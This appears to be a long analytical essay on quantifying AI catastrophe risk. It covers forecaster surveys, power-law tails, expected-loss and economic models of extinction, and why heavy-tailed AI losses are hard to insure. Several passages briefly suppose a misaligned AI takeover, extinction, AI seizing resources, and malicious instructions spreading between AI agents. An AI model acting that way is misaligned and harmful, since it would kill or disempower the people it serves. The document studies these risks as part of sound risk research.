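Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer survey with a much lower threshold than either of the tournament's. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered it in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster put it at 70%, and members of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

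The panel also considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a power law like the one for wars. If small disasters happen independently, a 62% chance of at least one means that about one is expected. But under a power law with an index of 0.6, a 5% chance of more than 800 million deaths would imply over 1,000 events with at least 50 deaths by 2050. Even the 1% chance under slow progress would imply about 200.

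A single power law through the experts' two answers would need an index of only about 0.18 with rapid progress, or 0.28 with slow progress. The first figure combines a forecast that assumes rapid progress with the 62%, which doesn't. Even if experts thought rapid progress made the smaller event 99% likely, the index would be only 0.27. Some events would also qualify through damage alone, and excluding them would lower the index further.

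If the index were 0.18, about two-thirds of the disasters that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone, compared with a quarter on the tournament experts' figures. The two surveys had different participants and took place four years apart, so we can't join their answers into one curve. But a mixture of ordinary incidents and a separate process, such as a takeover or an engineered pandemic, would fit both surveys much more easily than a single power law does. The separate process wouldn't have to be all-or-nothing, since it could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to everyone.

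Some of the panel's forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose safeguards before AI could kill 10% of humanity. On this view, harm is fairly likely to stop at a moderate disaster, partly because such a disaster would make an extreme one less likely. Extending a curve from moderate to extreme disasters would miss this effect.

For familiar kinds of harm, the panel's forecasts look much more like ordinary economic projections. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. These are yearly totals, which vary much less than losses from single attacks, so the fairly narrow range doesn't rule out a heavy tail for individual incidents.

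### How far can we trust the numbers?

Surveys can give very different probabilities for similar events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's experts thought that if an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of such an event gives about 16%. Participants in the Delphi study put a higher probability, 21.5%, on catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50.

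Part of the difference may come from the Delphi scale, which also counts harms such as a total surveillance state as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, especially about risks in their own specialty. They also note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

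The wording of a question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points to an earlier survey by the institute, in which a change of wording altered people's estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000. Because the tail index is a base-10 logarithm, overstating the chance of extinction by a factor of ten lowers the index by a full point. If the superforecasters really believed the chance of extinction from AI was 0.038% instead of 0.38%, their index for AI would be 1.75, almost the same as for nuclear war.

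Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar underestimate by the LEAP panel, whose median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

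Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that another group did better, with mostly accurate median forecasts for AI research benchmarks. Three-quarters of that group put more than a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. Their accuracy is only weak support for their pessimism, though, because predicting a benchmark one year ahead is a very different skill from predicting extinction.

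Underestimating AI progress probably makes forecasts of catastrophe too low, but its effect on their shape is less clear. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If faster progress also made extinction five times as likely, the tail index would stay the same, because the ratio between the two probabilities would not change. If more capable AI also made each catastrophe deadlier, the chance of extinction would rise by a larger factor. For example, if it rose tenfold while the chance of catastrophe rose fivefold, the tournament experts' index would fall from 0.60 to 0.30, and half of the catastrophes that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone.

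## How does the shape change expected-value calculations?

The expected loss from a hazard is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. In the two-point model, it is p × L. For example, a 10% chance of losing 8 billion lives is an expected loss of 800 million lives. Someone who accepts this model only has to estimate p, because every catastrophe has the same L.

Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, p, exactly, but the expected loss from a single gamble depends only on p's average. Suppose there is a 50% chance that p is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 19%. The overall chance of catastrophe is 10%, so the expected loss is the same as if everyone knew that p was 10%.

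### Which average of the risk?

People disagree about which kind of average to use. The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. The respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody can control. The essay then uses their answers in 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picks a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplies the six.

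About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or more. The essay's headline figure is their geometric mean, 1.6%, which it contrasts with the 18.7% from multiplying the survey's average answers. Because the answers are multiplied, one answer of 10% cuts the total risk to a tenth, and no later answer can raise it again, since even 100% leaves the total unchanged.

However, the ordinary average of the same simulations is about 9.7%. Random sampling can't lower this average, because when the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The 18.7% figure is higher only because the survey's "averages" were geometric means of the odds, which exceed ordinary averages when most answers are high.

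Expected loss depends on the ordinary average of the possible risks. If the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the ordinary average is 10%, while the geometric mean is 4.4%. Someone who relied on the geometric mean would refuse to pay $7 for insurance that paid $100 after a catastrophe, although the insurance would pay out $10 on average.

Geometric means can still be useful for combining different people's forecasts. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they were more accurate than ordinary averages. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the 5,000 results are opinions to combine or worlds we might be living in. If they are worlds we might be living in, as the essay treats them, the ordinary average is the right one for expected loss.

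The essay's main advice is to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, since the best precautions differ. This advice doesn't depend on the choice of average. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk but do as much harm as a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, we should take the precaution. But if we could first learn the true risk, we would take the precaution only if the risk was 19%, and the average harm would fall from 5% to 3%.

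The spread of p also matters if we face the same gamble many times. With a known 10% risk in each of ten periods, the chance of surviving all ten is 35%. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% in every period or 20% in every period, the chance is 55%, because we then have a 50% chance of facing no risk.

The essay acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are related. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a similar issue about the four protections in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's survival stories. He argues that someone with no idea how well the protections work should give destruction a higher probability than they might first think, because of how the protections are related. Suppose each protection's chance of failure is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The average chance that all four fail is 6.25% if their chances of failure are independent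 of each other, but 20% if all four have the same chance of failure.

### Expected deaths under a power law

With a continuous range of harm, p and L are no longer enough. For the capped power law, let p be the chance of at least m deaths, a the tail index, and M the number of people alive. The expected number of deaths in disasters that kill at least m people is the area under the exceedance curve:

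p × m × [(M/m)^(1−a) − a] / (1 − a).

If a is exactly 1, the expected number is p × m × [1 + ln(M/m)]. In both cases, extinction contributes

p × m × (M/m)^(1−a).

Suppose there is a 10% chance of at least 1 million deaths and a cap of 8 billion. With a tail index of 0.5, the expected number of deaths is 17.8 million, and half of that comes from extinction. The last column of the table shows the chance of extinction that would give the same expected deaths in a two-point model.

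| Tail index | Expected deaths | Share from extinction | Matching two-point chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 113 million | 75% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 17.8 million | 50% | 0.22% |
| 0.75 | 3.5 million | 27% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1.0 million | 10% | 0.012% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 million | 0.4% | 0.004% |

If the index a is below 1 and the cap is far above m, extinction's share is about 1 − a. This approximation becomes less accurate as a approaches 1. At an index of 0.9, the share is 16%, compared with the 10% given by the approximation.

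Replacing a power law with a two-point model can make the estimate of expected deaths too low or too high. Under a power law with an index of 0.5, the chance of extinction is 0.11%. Counting only extinction gives 8.9 million expected deaths, half the power law's total. Treating the whole 10% chance of a major disaster as a chance of extinction gives 800 million, 45 times that total.

The average p is enough to calculate expected deaths, but the average tail index isn't, as it wasn't for the chance of extinction. If the index is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 1, expected deaths are 44 million, but using the average index would give only 10 million.

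### Which precautions save the most lives?

The shape can also change which precautions are best. Consider three measures that cost the same:

- **General prevention** halves the chance of every disaster.
- **Damage control** halves the deaths in disasters that would kill fewer than 1 billion people.
- **Extinction prevention** stops only the disasters that would kill everyone.

The table shows the percentage of expected deaths that each measure prevents, counting only disasters that kill at least a million people.

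| Measure | Two-point model | Index 0.25 | Index 0.5 | Index 0.75 | Index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prevention | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Damage control | 0% | 3% | 9% | 20% | 35% |
| Extinction prevention | 100% | 75% | 50% | 27% | 10% |

Extinction prevention is the best of the three measures in the two-point model. It ties with general prevention at an index of 0.5 and is the worst of the three at an index of 1. Damage control does nothing in the two-point model because that model contains no smaller disasters.

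A separate process that kills everyone could reverse the ranking again. If we added a 1% chance of such a process to the power law with an index of 1, that process would account for about 99% of expected deaths, and preventing extinction would save far more lives than anything else.

The ranking also depends on what we count as a loss. Suppose we count extinction as the loss of 80 billion lives instead of 8 billion, because it also prevents future generations from existing. Preventing extinction is then the best measure in every column, though only narrowly at an index of 1, where it removes 53% of the expected loss.

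In these calculations, preventing extinction means preventing the whole disaster. A refuge that kept 8 million people alive would also prevent extinction but save only 0.1% of the lives at stake. Its value would therefore depend almost entirely on how much we care about the long-run future.

None of the measures improves futures without a disaster, so the table leaves out what MacAskill and Assadi call trajectory impact.

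### When the expected loss has no limit

The cap on deaths keeps these expected losses finite. With a tail index of 0.5, making the cap four times as large would roughly double expected deaths, and removing it would make them infinite. Deaths have an obvious limit, but economists usually measure losses in wellbeing, and those losses may have no limit.

Weitzman's dismal theorem concerns how much people should give up today to have one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the distant future. That depends on how poor they might be by then, because an extra unit is worth more to a poor person. In Weitzman's standard case, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's level and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to someone who has lost 90% of their consumption as it is at today's level.

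The theorem has three main conditions:

1. The value of an extra unit keeps rising without limit as consumption approaches zero.
2. People don't know how widely outcomes vary and have to estimate it from a limited amount of data. This uncertainty gives the logarithm of consumption a power-law tail, even if a bell curve would describe it once the true spread was known.
3. Nothing known in advance limits how bad the losses could be.

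Under these conditions, the amount people should give up has no limit. Suppose the logarithm of consumption has a tail index of 3. A 99.995% fall in consumption is then one-eighth as likely as a 99.3% fall. But if η is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth about 22,000 times as much after the larger fall. The value rises much faster than the probability falls, so the most extreme outcomes dominate the average.

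Weitzman thought the problem was more than a mathematical oddity about infinity. His model includes a minimum level of consumption, which he derived from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. If avoiding certain catastrophe is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level. If it is worth 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth 100 times as much as at 1%. The minimum makes the answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on its level, which nobody knows how to set.

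The two-point model avoids the divergence because no outcome is worse than L, but this only works if the modeller chooses a finite L. If extinction means zero consumption and we use Weitzman's formula without a minimum level of consumption, L is infinite, and so is the expected loss for any p above zero.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that treating zero consumption as infinitely bad would justify absurd sacrifices. For example, we should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻²⁰. Nordhaus preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as governments put a finite value on saving a life.

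He also argued that heavy tails aren't enough for the theorem to hold. In his simpler model, consumption has a power-law tail, rather than its logarithm, so the result depends on whether the tail is heavy enough relative to people's aversion to risk (η). He tested this with falls in output per person across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of his ten-year periods, and most of his estimates of the tail index were around 4. With an index of 3, for example, he concluded that the theorem would require an η of at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

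This overstates the margin of safety. Expected wellbeing becomes infinitely negative at an η of 4, but Nordhaus was discussing the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, which becomes infinite when η equals the tail index, 3 in his example. For the most extreme falls, he estimated an index of only about 2.3, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.75. That is close to the η of 2 that Weitzman considered plausible. National recessions and wars since 1950 also can't show how likely the whole world economy is to be destroyed.

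Nordhaus's stronger point is that the dismal theorem doesn't include any policies, so we can't use it to choose between them. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their infinite expected harm would be the same whatever we did. Still, he thought the theorem was a good reason to pay attention to extreme events, such as "robotic enslavement".

### Can the value of the future be undefined?

If the future could be extremely good as well as extremely bad, its expected value might not exist at all. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, you win 2^n/n when n is odd and lose the same amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

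1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ...

Adding the terms in this order gives about 0.69, but taking two positive terms for each negative one gives about 1.04. Other orders can give any total. Since the outcomes have no correct order, the game has no expected value.

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that humanity's future may have the same problem. He imagines civilisation spreading to places so far apart that no disaster in one could reach the others. Each settlement might found new ones or die out. If settlements found new ones at least as often as they die out, the total number of years they survive can have an extremely heavy tail. Life in them might also be good or bad on average.

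Wilkinson simplifies this to a distribution in which both very good and very bad futures have a tail index of 0.5. Without a cap, the good futures contribute positive infinity to the average and the bad ones contribute negative infinity, so the average is undefined. It stays undefined even if good futures are more likely than bad ones. Someone who thinks the model is probably wrong still has this problem, because giving the model any probability above zero makes the overall average undefined.

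If we could compare actions only by their expected value, we couldn't say that saving a child's life was better than doing nothing. We couldn't even say that two actions with identical consequences were equally good. Wilkinson considers this absurd. He thinks a stronger version of expected value theory lets us make these comparisons without requiring us to be averse to risk or to care less about people in the distant future.

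A firm limit on the total value of the future would also solve the problem. Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may be physically impossible, but argues that we don't know that it is. Two-point models of the future assume a limit, so their finite expected values are not evidence that one exists.

### Economic growth against extinction

Economists have mostly studied AI catastrophe with models close to the two-point model. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his finding that the growth is worth the risk only if people value extra wealth almost logarithmically or expect AI to greatly lengthen their lives.

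A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's consumption is worth 4.5 units of wellbeing, and let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level. If wellbeing is logarithmic, it equals 4.5 + ln(c) and has no upper limit. If it is instead 5.5 − 1/c, it can never exceed 5.5. The table shows the largest risk of immediate death that people should accept in return for immediate gains.

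| What AI provides if people survive | Logarithmic | Limited to 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the consumption | 34% | 17% |
| 100 times the consumption | 51% | 18% |
| Unlimited consumption | Almost 100% | 18% |
| 10 times the consumption and twice as many remaining years | 67% | 58% |

If wellbeing has a limit, people who are already comfortable gain little from immense wealth. They could still gain from longer lives, which add more years of wellbeing.

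Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Jones values a life at $10 million, a standard American estimate, and ignores future generations.

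He finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk varied between 0% and 2% and most other assumptions varied too. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, typically when the risk was small or hard to reduce. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

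But the March 2025 version of the model seems to undercount the cost. It compares the value of people's remaining lives with one year of spending, although the spending continues for ten years. In rough dollar terms, reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of the average American's $56,000 annual consumption for ten years would cost about $88,000.

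If we count all ten years and keep Jones's other main assumptions, the best level of spending is zero for a 1% risk. Spending 1% of GDP becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about 2.6%. The best level is about 8% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Jones's conclusion that at least 1% is usually justified doesn't follow for the risks he simulated, but it could for the median answer of 5% or 10% in Grace and colleagues' survey. It could also hold for lower risks if the first safety measures were especially effective or we cared about future generations. Jones triples the value of avoiding extinction when he adds one future generation. In the corrected calculation, that would justify spending about 2.6% of GDP on a 1% risk.

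Jones's simulations also average over uncertainty unusually, by calculating the best level of spending for each set of assumptions, as if people would know which set was true before they decided. People who have to decide before they know should choose the level with the best average result. In this model, the benefit of spending is proportional to the initial risk, the share of it that spending could remove, and the value of life. If these three are uncertain but independent, only their averages affect that choice, as with p in the two-point model.

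*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares several possible outcomes of an AI takeover. In the best one, called "cornucopia", an AI that shares human goals runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit. In others, a misaligned AI causes extinction, either immediately or later, perhaps after a chance event or after the AI learns something or gains a new ability.

They find that a planner acting for all of humanity should pay a lot to reduce the risk of extinction. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner would often prefer not to build such AI. As in Jones's earlier work, this changes only if extra wealth can increase wellbeing without limit, but even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

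Even if every catastrophe kills everyone, the value of the future depends on when extinction happens, so it can fall anywhere between the extremes of the two-point model. Suppose people live equally well every year until extinction, and we discount future wellbeing by 1% a year. A society that lasts 50 years then achieves 39% of the value of one that lasts forever, and one that lasts 100 years achieves 63%.

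### What would intermediate harms change?

Jones's main example could include smaller disasters with little change. Since it ignores future generations, only each person's chance of dying matters. A 1% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a 10% chance that a random tenth of the population dies, and we could replace the chance of extinction with the expected share of people killed. Under the power law with an index of 0.5, that share is 0.22%, twice the chance of extinction, so counting only extinction would miss half the benefit of preventing disasters.

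The equivalence fails if the calculation includes future generations, because the survivors of a smaller disaster could still have children. Two distributions with the same expected deaths could then justify very different amounts of spending.

Disasters that leave people alive but poorer would also affect the choice between growth and safety. In the example where wellbeing can't exceed 5.5, permanently halving consumption reduces wellbeing from 4.5 to 3.5, or 22%. A 10% chance of such a loss is as bad as a 2.2% chance of immediate death. If AI would make people ten times as rich but has a 10% chance of halving their consumption instead, the largest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 17% to 13%.

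Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and misuse, so they say the total existential risk is higher than their analysis suggests. Including these harms would raise the value of general safety work, but it could also shift some spending towards measures such as stronger hospitals and power grids, which would not help in a catastrophe that nobody survives.

Intermediate outcomes could also make a takeover less bad than these models assume. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, earlier economic work assumes that a misaligned superintelligence will harm people and doesn't ask what incentives it would have to help or harm them. If a takeover had a 10% chance of happening but killed everyone in half of cases and nobody in the rest, expected deaths would be 400 million instead of 800 million. Someone who also valued freedom would have to decide how bad it would be to survive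 under an AI's permanent control, and that judgment could matter as much as the probability of a takeover.

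## How does the shape change what can be insured?

An insurer has to be able to pay claims even in a bad year, so it needs to know how far losses could exceed the expected loss. Two risks with the same expected loss can therefore cost very different amounts to insure.

Insurance works by *pooling* risk. Many customers each pay a *premium*, and the insurer uses the money to compensate the few who suffer losses. Suppose 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. A company that relied on its own savings would need $1 million on hand, although its expected loss is only $10,000. Together, the companies expect ten losses a year and have about a 0.3% chance of more than 19. An insurer with $19 million, or $19,000 per company, could pay every claim in almost any year.

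Premiums would cover the $10 million in expected claims. The other $9 million is *capital*, which investors provide in case of a bad year. If they want to earn 8% a year for taking the risk, capital adds $720,000 to the yearly cost, or $720 per company.

### Dividing a loss into layers

Insurers usually divide a large loss into layers. The policyholder pays the first part, the insurer pays the next part up to a limit, and *reinsurers*, which insure insurers, pay losses above that. The state sometimes pays the rest. The height of the exceedance curve at the bottom of a layer is the chance that a loss reaches that layer, and the area under the curve between the bottom and top of the layer is its expected cost.

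The table compares two invented risks for an AI developer. The first is a 10% yearly chance of losing at least $1 million, with losses following a power law up to a cap of $1 trillion. The power law's index is 0.7, similar to the estimates for data breaches. The second is a 0.2% yearly chance of losing exactly $1 trillion, with no chance of any other loss.

| Layer | Power law: chance of paying | Power law: expected cost | Two-point: chance of paying | Two-point: expected cost |
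|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: first $1 million | 10% | $100,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| Insurer: $1 million to $100 million | 10% | $1.0 million | 0.2% | $0.2 million |
| Reinsurers: $100 million to $10 billion | 0.4% | $4.0 million | 0.2% | $19.8 million |
| State: $10 billion to $1 trillion | 0.016% | $15.7 million | 0.2% | $1.98 billion |

Under the power law, the insurer has to pay claims in its layer often enough to learn from them, while the state almost never pays for losses in its own layer. The state's layer still accounts for about three-quarters of the expected cost because the power law's index is below 1.

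In the two-point model, either every layer of insurance pays in full in the same year or none pays, so dividing the loss doesn't create a safer part for private insurers to take. They would also learn very little from experience, since there is a 90% chance of no claims in 50 years.

### When pooling increases the risk

Pooling usually makes the average loss more predictable. If independent losses follow a bell curve, the average of 100 of them has a tenth of the spread of a single loss. If the tail is heavy enough, pooling makes the average less predictable than a single loss.

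Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, analyse this problem using *stable* distributions. If independent losses follow a stable distribution, their sum has the same shape as a single loss, apart from its scale and position. With a tail index of a, the average of n losses has the spread of a single loss multiplied by

n^(1/a − 1).

At an index of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the average of n losses has the same spread as n times a single loss. With ten times as many customers, an insurer collects ten times the premiums, but its typical largest loss is 100 times as large. If the insurer needed $10 million in reserves to keep its chance of running out at 1% with one customer, it would need $1 billion per customer with 100 customers.

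At a tail index of 0.7, the average of 100 losses has about seven times the spread of one loss. At an index of 1, the average has the same spread as one loss, and at 1.5 it has about a fifth of the spread. The fitted indices for wars, pandemics, data breaches and nuclear accidents are all below 1, so pooling such losses without a limit would leave an insurer worse off.

Real losses have limits, so Ibragimov and Walden show that pooling works again with enough independent risks, but adding the first few can still increase the danger. They calculated when this happens for a tail index of 0.85, measuring danger by the loss that an insurer has a 1% chance of exceeding. Holding two risks equally is clearly worse than holding one if the maximum loss is more than about 2,700 times that amount. For 35 risks, the threshold is about 25,000 times. These estimates are cautious, and the real thresholds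 could be much lower.

Insurers might refuse to cover a risk that they could manage together. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden show in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* that this can happen when losses have heavy tails and insurers can't lose more than they own. Even if the whole market has enough capital to share the risk, each insurer may be unwilling to start covering it. A central agency could then help by coordinating them.

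### What a limit on cover can do

A policy limit caps the insurer's loss on each customer. Suppose 1,000 independent customers all have the power-law risk in the table, and an insurer covers each for losses between $1 million and $100 million. It expects to pay $994 million a year, with a standard deviation of $241 million. If it holds three standard deviations as capital at a cost of 8%, the capital costs only about $58,000 per customer, on top of an expected loss of $994,000.

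Raising the limit to $10 billion would make the standard deviation of the insurer's payments about as large as the expected payments. The insurer would then need about 17,000 customers for its payments to be as predictable as before. The lower limit makes the first layers of loss insurable but leaves the largest losses with the customer, the victims or the state.

Limits protect an insurer much less if many customers suffer losses at once. Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, provide over 80% of the general-purpose AI models that businesses use in their own products, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault in one model could therefore cause losses for thousands of businesses. If all 1,000 customers in the example reached the $100 million limit together, the insurer would owe $99 billion, about 100 times what it expects to pay in a year.

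Even a weak correlation between customers' losses can undo much of the benefit of pooling. Legal Planet's *Insurance in a Complex World* (2009) gives the example of floods. Floods in two randomly chosen American counties are almost unrelated, but a pattern appears across hundreds of counties because large weather systems affect distant places. If losses had a correlation of just 1% between every pair of customers, 10,000 customers would spread the risk only about as well as 100 independent ones.

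Trout and colleagues point out that AI providers run several kinds of model and that most developers of AI products keep a backup from another provider. These precautions would help during an outage, but would help less against a weakness that all the models share, such as susceptibility to a malicious instruction that spreads from one AI agent to another.

### Paying for one enormous loss

The 0.2% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. But a private insurer that promised to pay in full would need $1 trillion available. If that capital cost 8% a year, it would add $80 billion to the yearly premium, bringing it to about $82 billion, or 41 times the expected loss.

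The price is high because insurers have no similar, independent risks to pool this one with. If there were 500 such risks, insurers could hold $4 trillion in capital against all of them and pay every claim in 99.6% of years. Capital would then cost $640 million a year for each risk instead of $80 billion. But there is only one world economy in which AI could cause a trillion-dollar disaster. A government can avoid much of the cost of capital by borrowing or raising taxes after the disaster, as long as enough of the economy survives to tax.

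*Catastrophe bonds* raise capital from other investors. Buyers put money into a protected fund and receive high yearly payments, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI developers. It assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and so would demand yearly payments of 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million. That is at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss, although the proposal suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

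An AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of investors' shares in technology companies, which makes AI catastrophe bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds. Deciding when the bonds should pay out is also difficult. A court ruling could take years, and a simple measurement, such as how many resources an AI system has seized, might not reliably identify a catastrophe.

AI Frontiers argues that the price of the bonds would reveal how dangerous investors thought AI was. But investors would lose the same amount whether a disaster barely passed the threshold or was a thousand times worse, so the price would reflect the chance of passing the threshold and give little information about the tail beyond it. The price might not reflect the risk of extinction at all, because investors would have no use for the money if everyone were dead.

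No payment could compensate anyone for extinction, so only preventing it has value. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against the risk of extinction, but they suggest that insuring smaller, related risks might still help control that risk. Whether this would help depends on how closely the causes of the smaller risks are related to the causes of extinction.

### What insurers will cover

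In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes with losses below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They put the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, below this threshold, with American losses in the tens of billions. The attacks of 11 September 2001, at about $150 billion, and COVID-19, at about $20 trillion, exceeded it.

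The line describes what the whole market could absorb. A single customer can buy far less, since the new AI-specific policies pay at most $50 million. Trout and colleagues think a single business could get billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if insurers share data, test AI systems and agree on safety standards. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which maintains one of the standards the report compares and would benefit if insurers followed the report's advice. The forecast of rapid growth therefore deserves more caution than the warning about losses that private insurers can't cover.

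For now, many insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Most of their existing exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary business policies that never mention AI, so they haven't charged for it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the American research institute CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. A standard exclusion for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could leave a customer without cover because of an unproven accusation. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

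CSIS also describes a test that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied to generative AI. The technology failed three of nine criteria for insurability, including the size of the maximum possible loss. It also failed the information criterion, because insurers can't easily check which models a customer uses or how carefully it uses them. Customers with the most dangerous systems may therefore be the most eager to buy insurance.

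The largest AI developers have trouble finding enough cover even for ordinary lawsuits. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Developers also pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms usually limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

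Exclusions could make the remaining risk easier to insure if they removed only the losses that many customers would suffer together. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of the underlying AI models for now, while covering mistakes in how a business uses them. But insurers would need detailed records to tell which of the two caused a loss. Without those records, the exclusion would replace uncertainty about the policy's price with disputes over whether each claim is covered.

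### Nuclear power and terrorism

Governments have helped insurers with catastrophic risks before. When private insurers would not fully cover American nuclear power stations, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

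Terrorism insurance followed a similar path. According to CSIS, Britain created Pool Re, a shared reinsurance fund, in 1993 after bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers also began to exclude terrorism. Lenders required cover that companies could no longer buy, which halted major construction projects and grounded commercial flights. The US government's terrorism insurance programme, created in 2002, brought insurers back.

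For AI, Trout and colleagues suggest combining private insurance, catastrophe bonds and state support with a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. The leading AI developers would insure one another. The mutual would do little to spread the largest risks, because it would have few members and the tails are heavy, but its members would have a strong reason to inspect each other and pay for safety research. A separate insurer for AI also fits the prediction in Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee's *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures* that specialised insurers will cover risks that are few in number or correlated.

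The nuclear industry formed a mutual of this kind, which gives discounts to safer power stations. Trout and colleagues credit the mutual and the industry's inspections with a sharp fall in serious incidents since Three Mile Island. But the heavier tail that Wheatley and colleagues found after that accident suggests inspections may do less to prevent the largest losses.

The comparison with AI is also open to doubt because, as CSIS notes, the American nuclear system covers roughly a hundred reactors in known places under a single regulator, whereas thousands of businesses can use one AI model. State support can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has had this effect, because it is a simple subsidy. They argue that a government should instead attach conditions to its promise to pay, such as security requirements or premiums.

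In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil objects to the nuclear model because Price-Anderson limits what nuclear companies have to pay and leaves the public with the rest. He thinks this might be acceptable for reactors, because regulators know how to make them safe, but that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants AI developers to pay for harms in the tail themselves.

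### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

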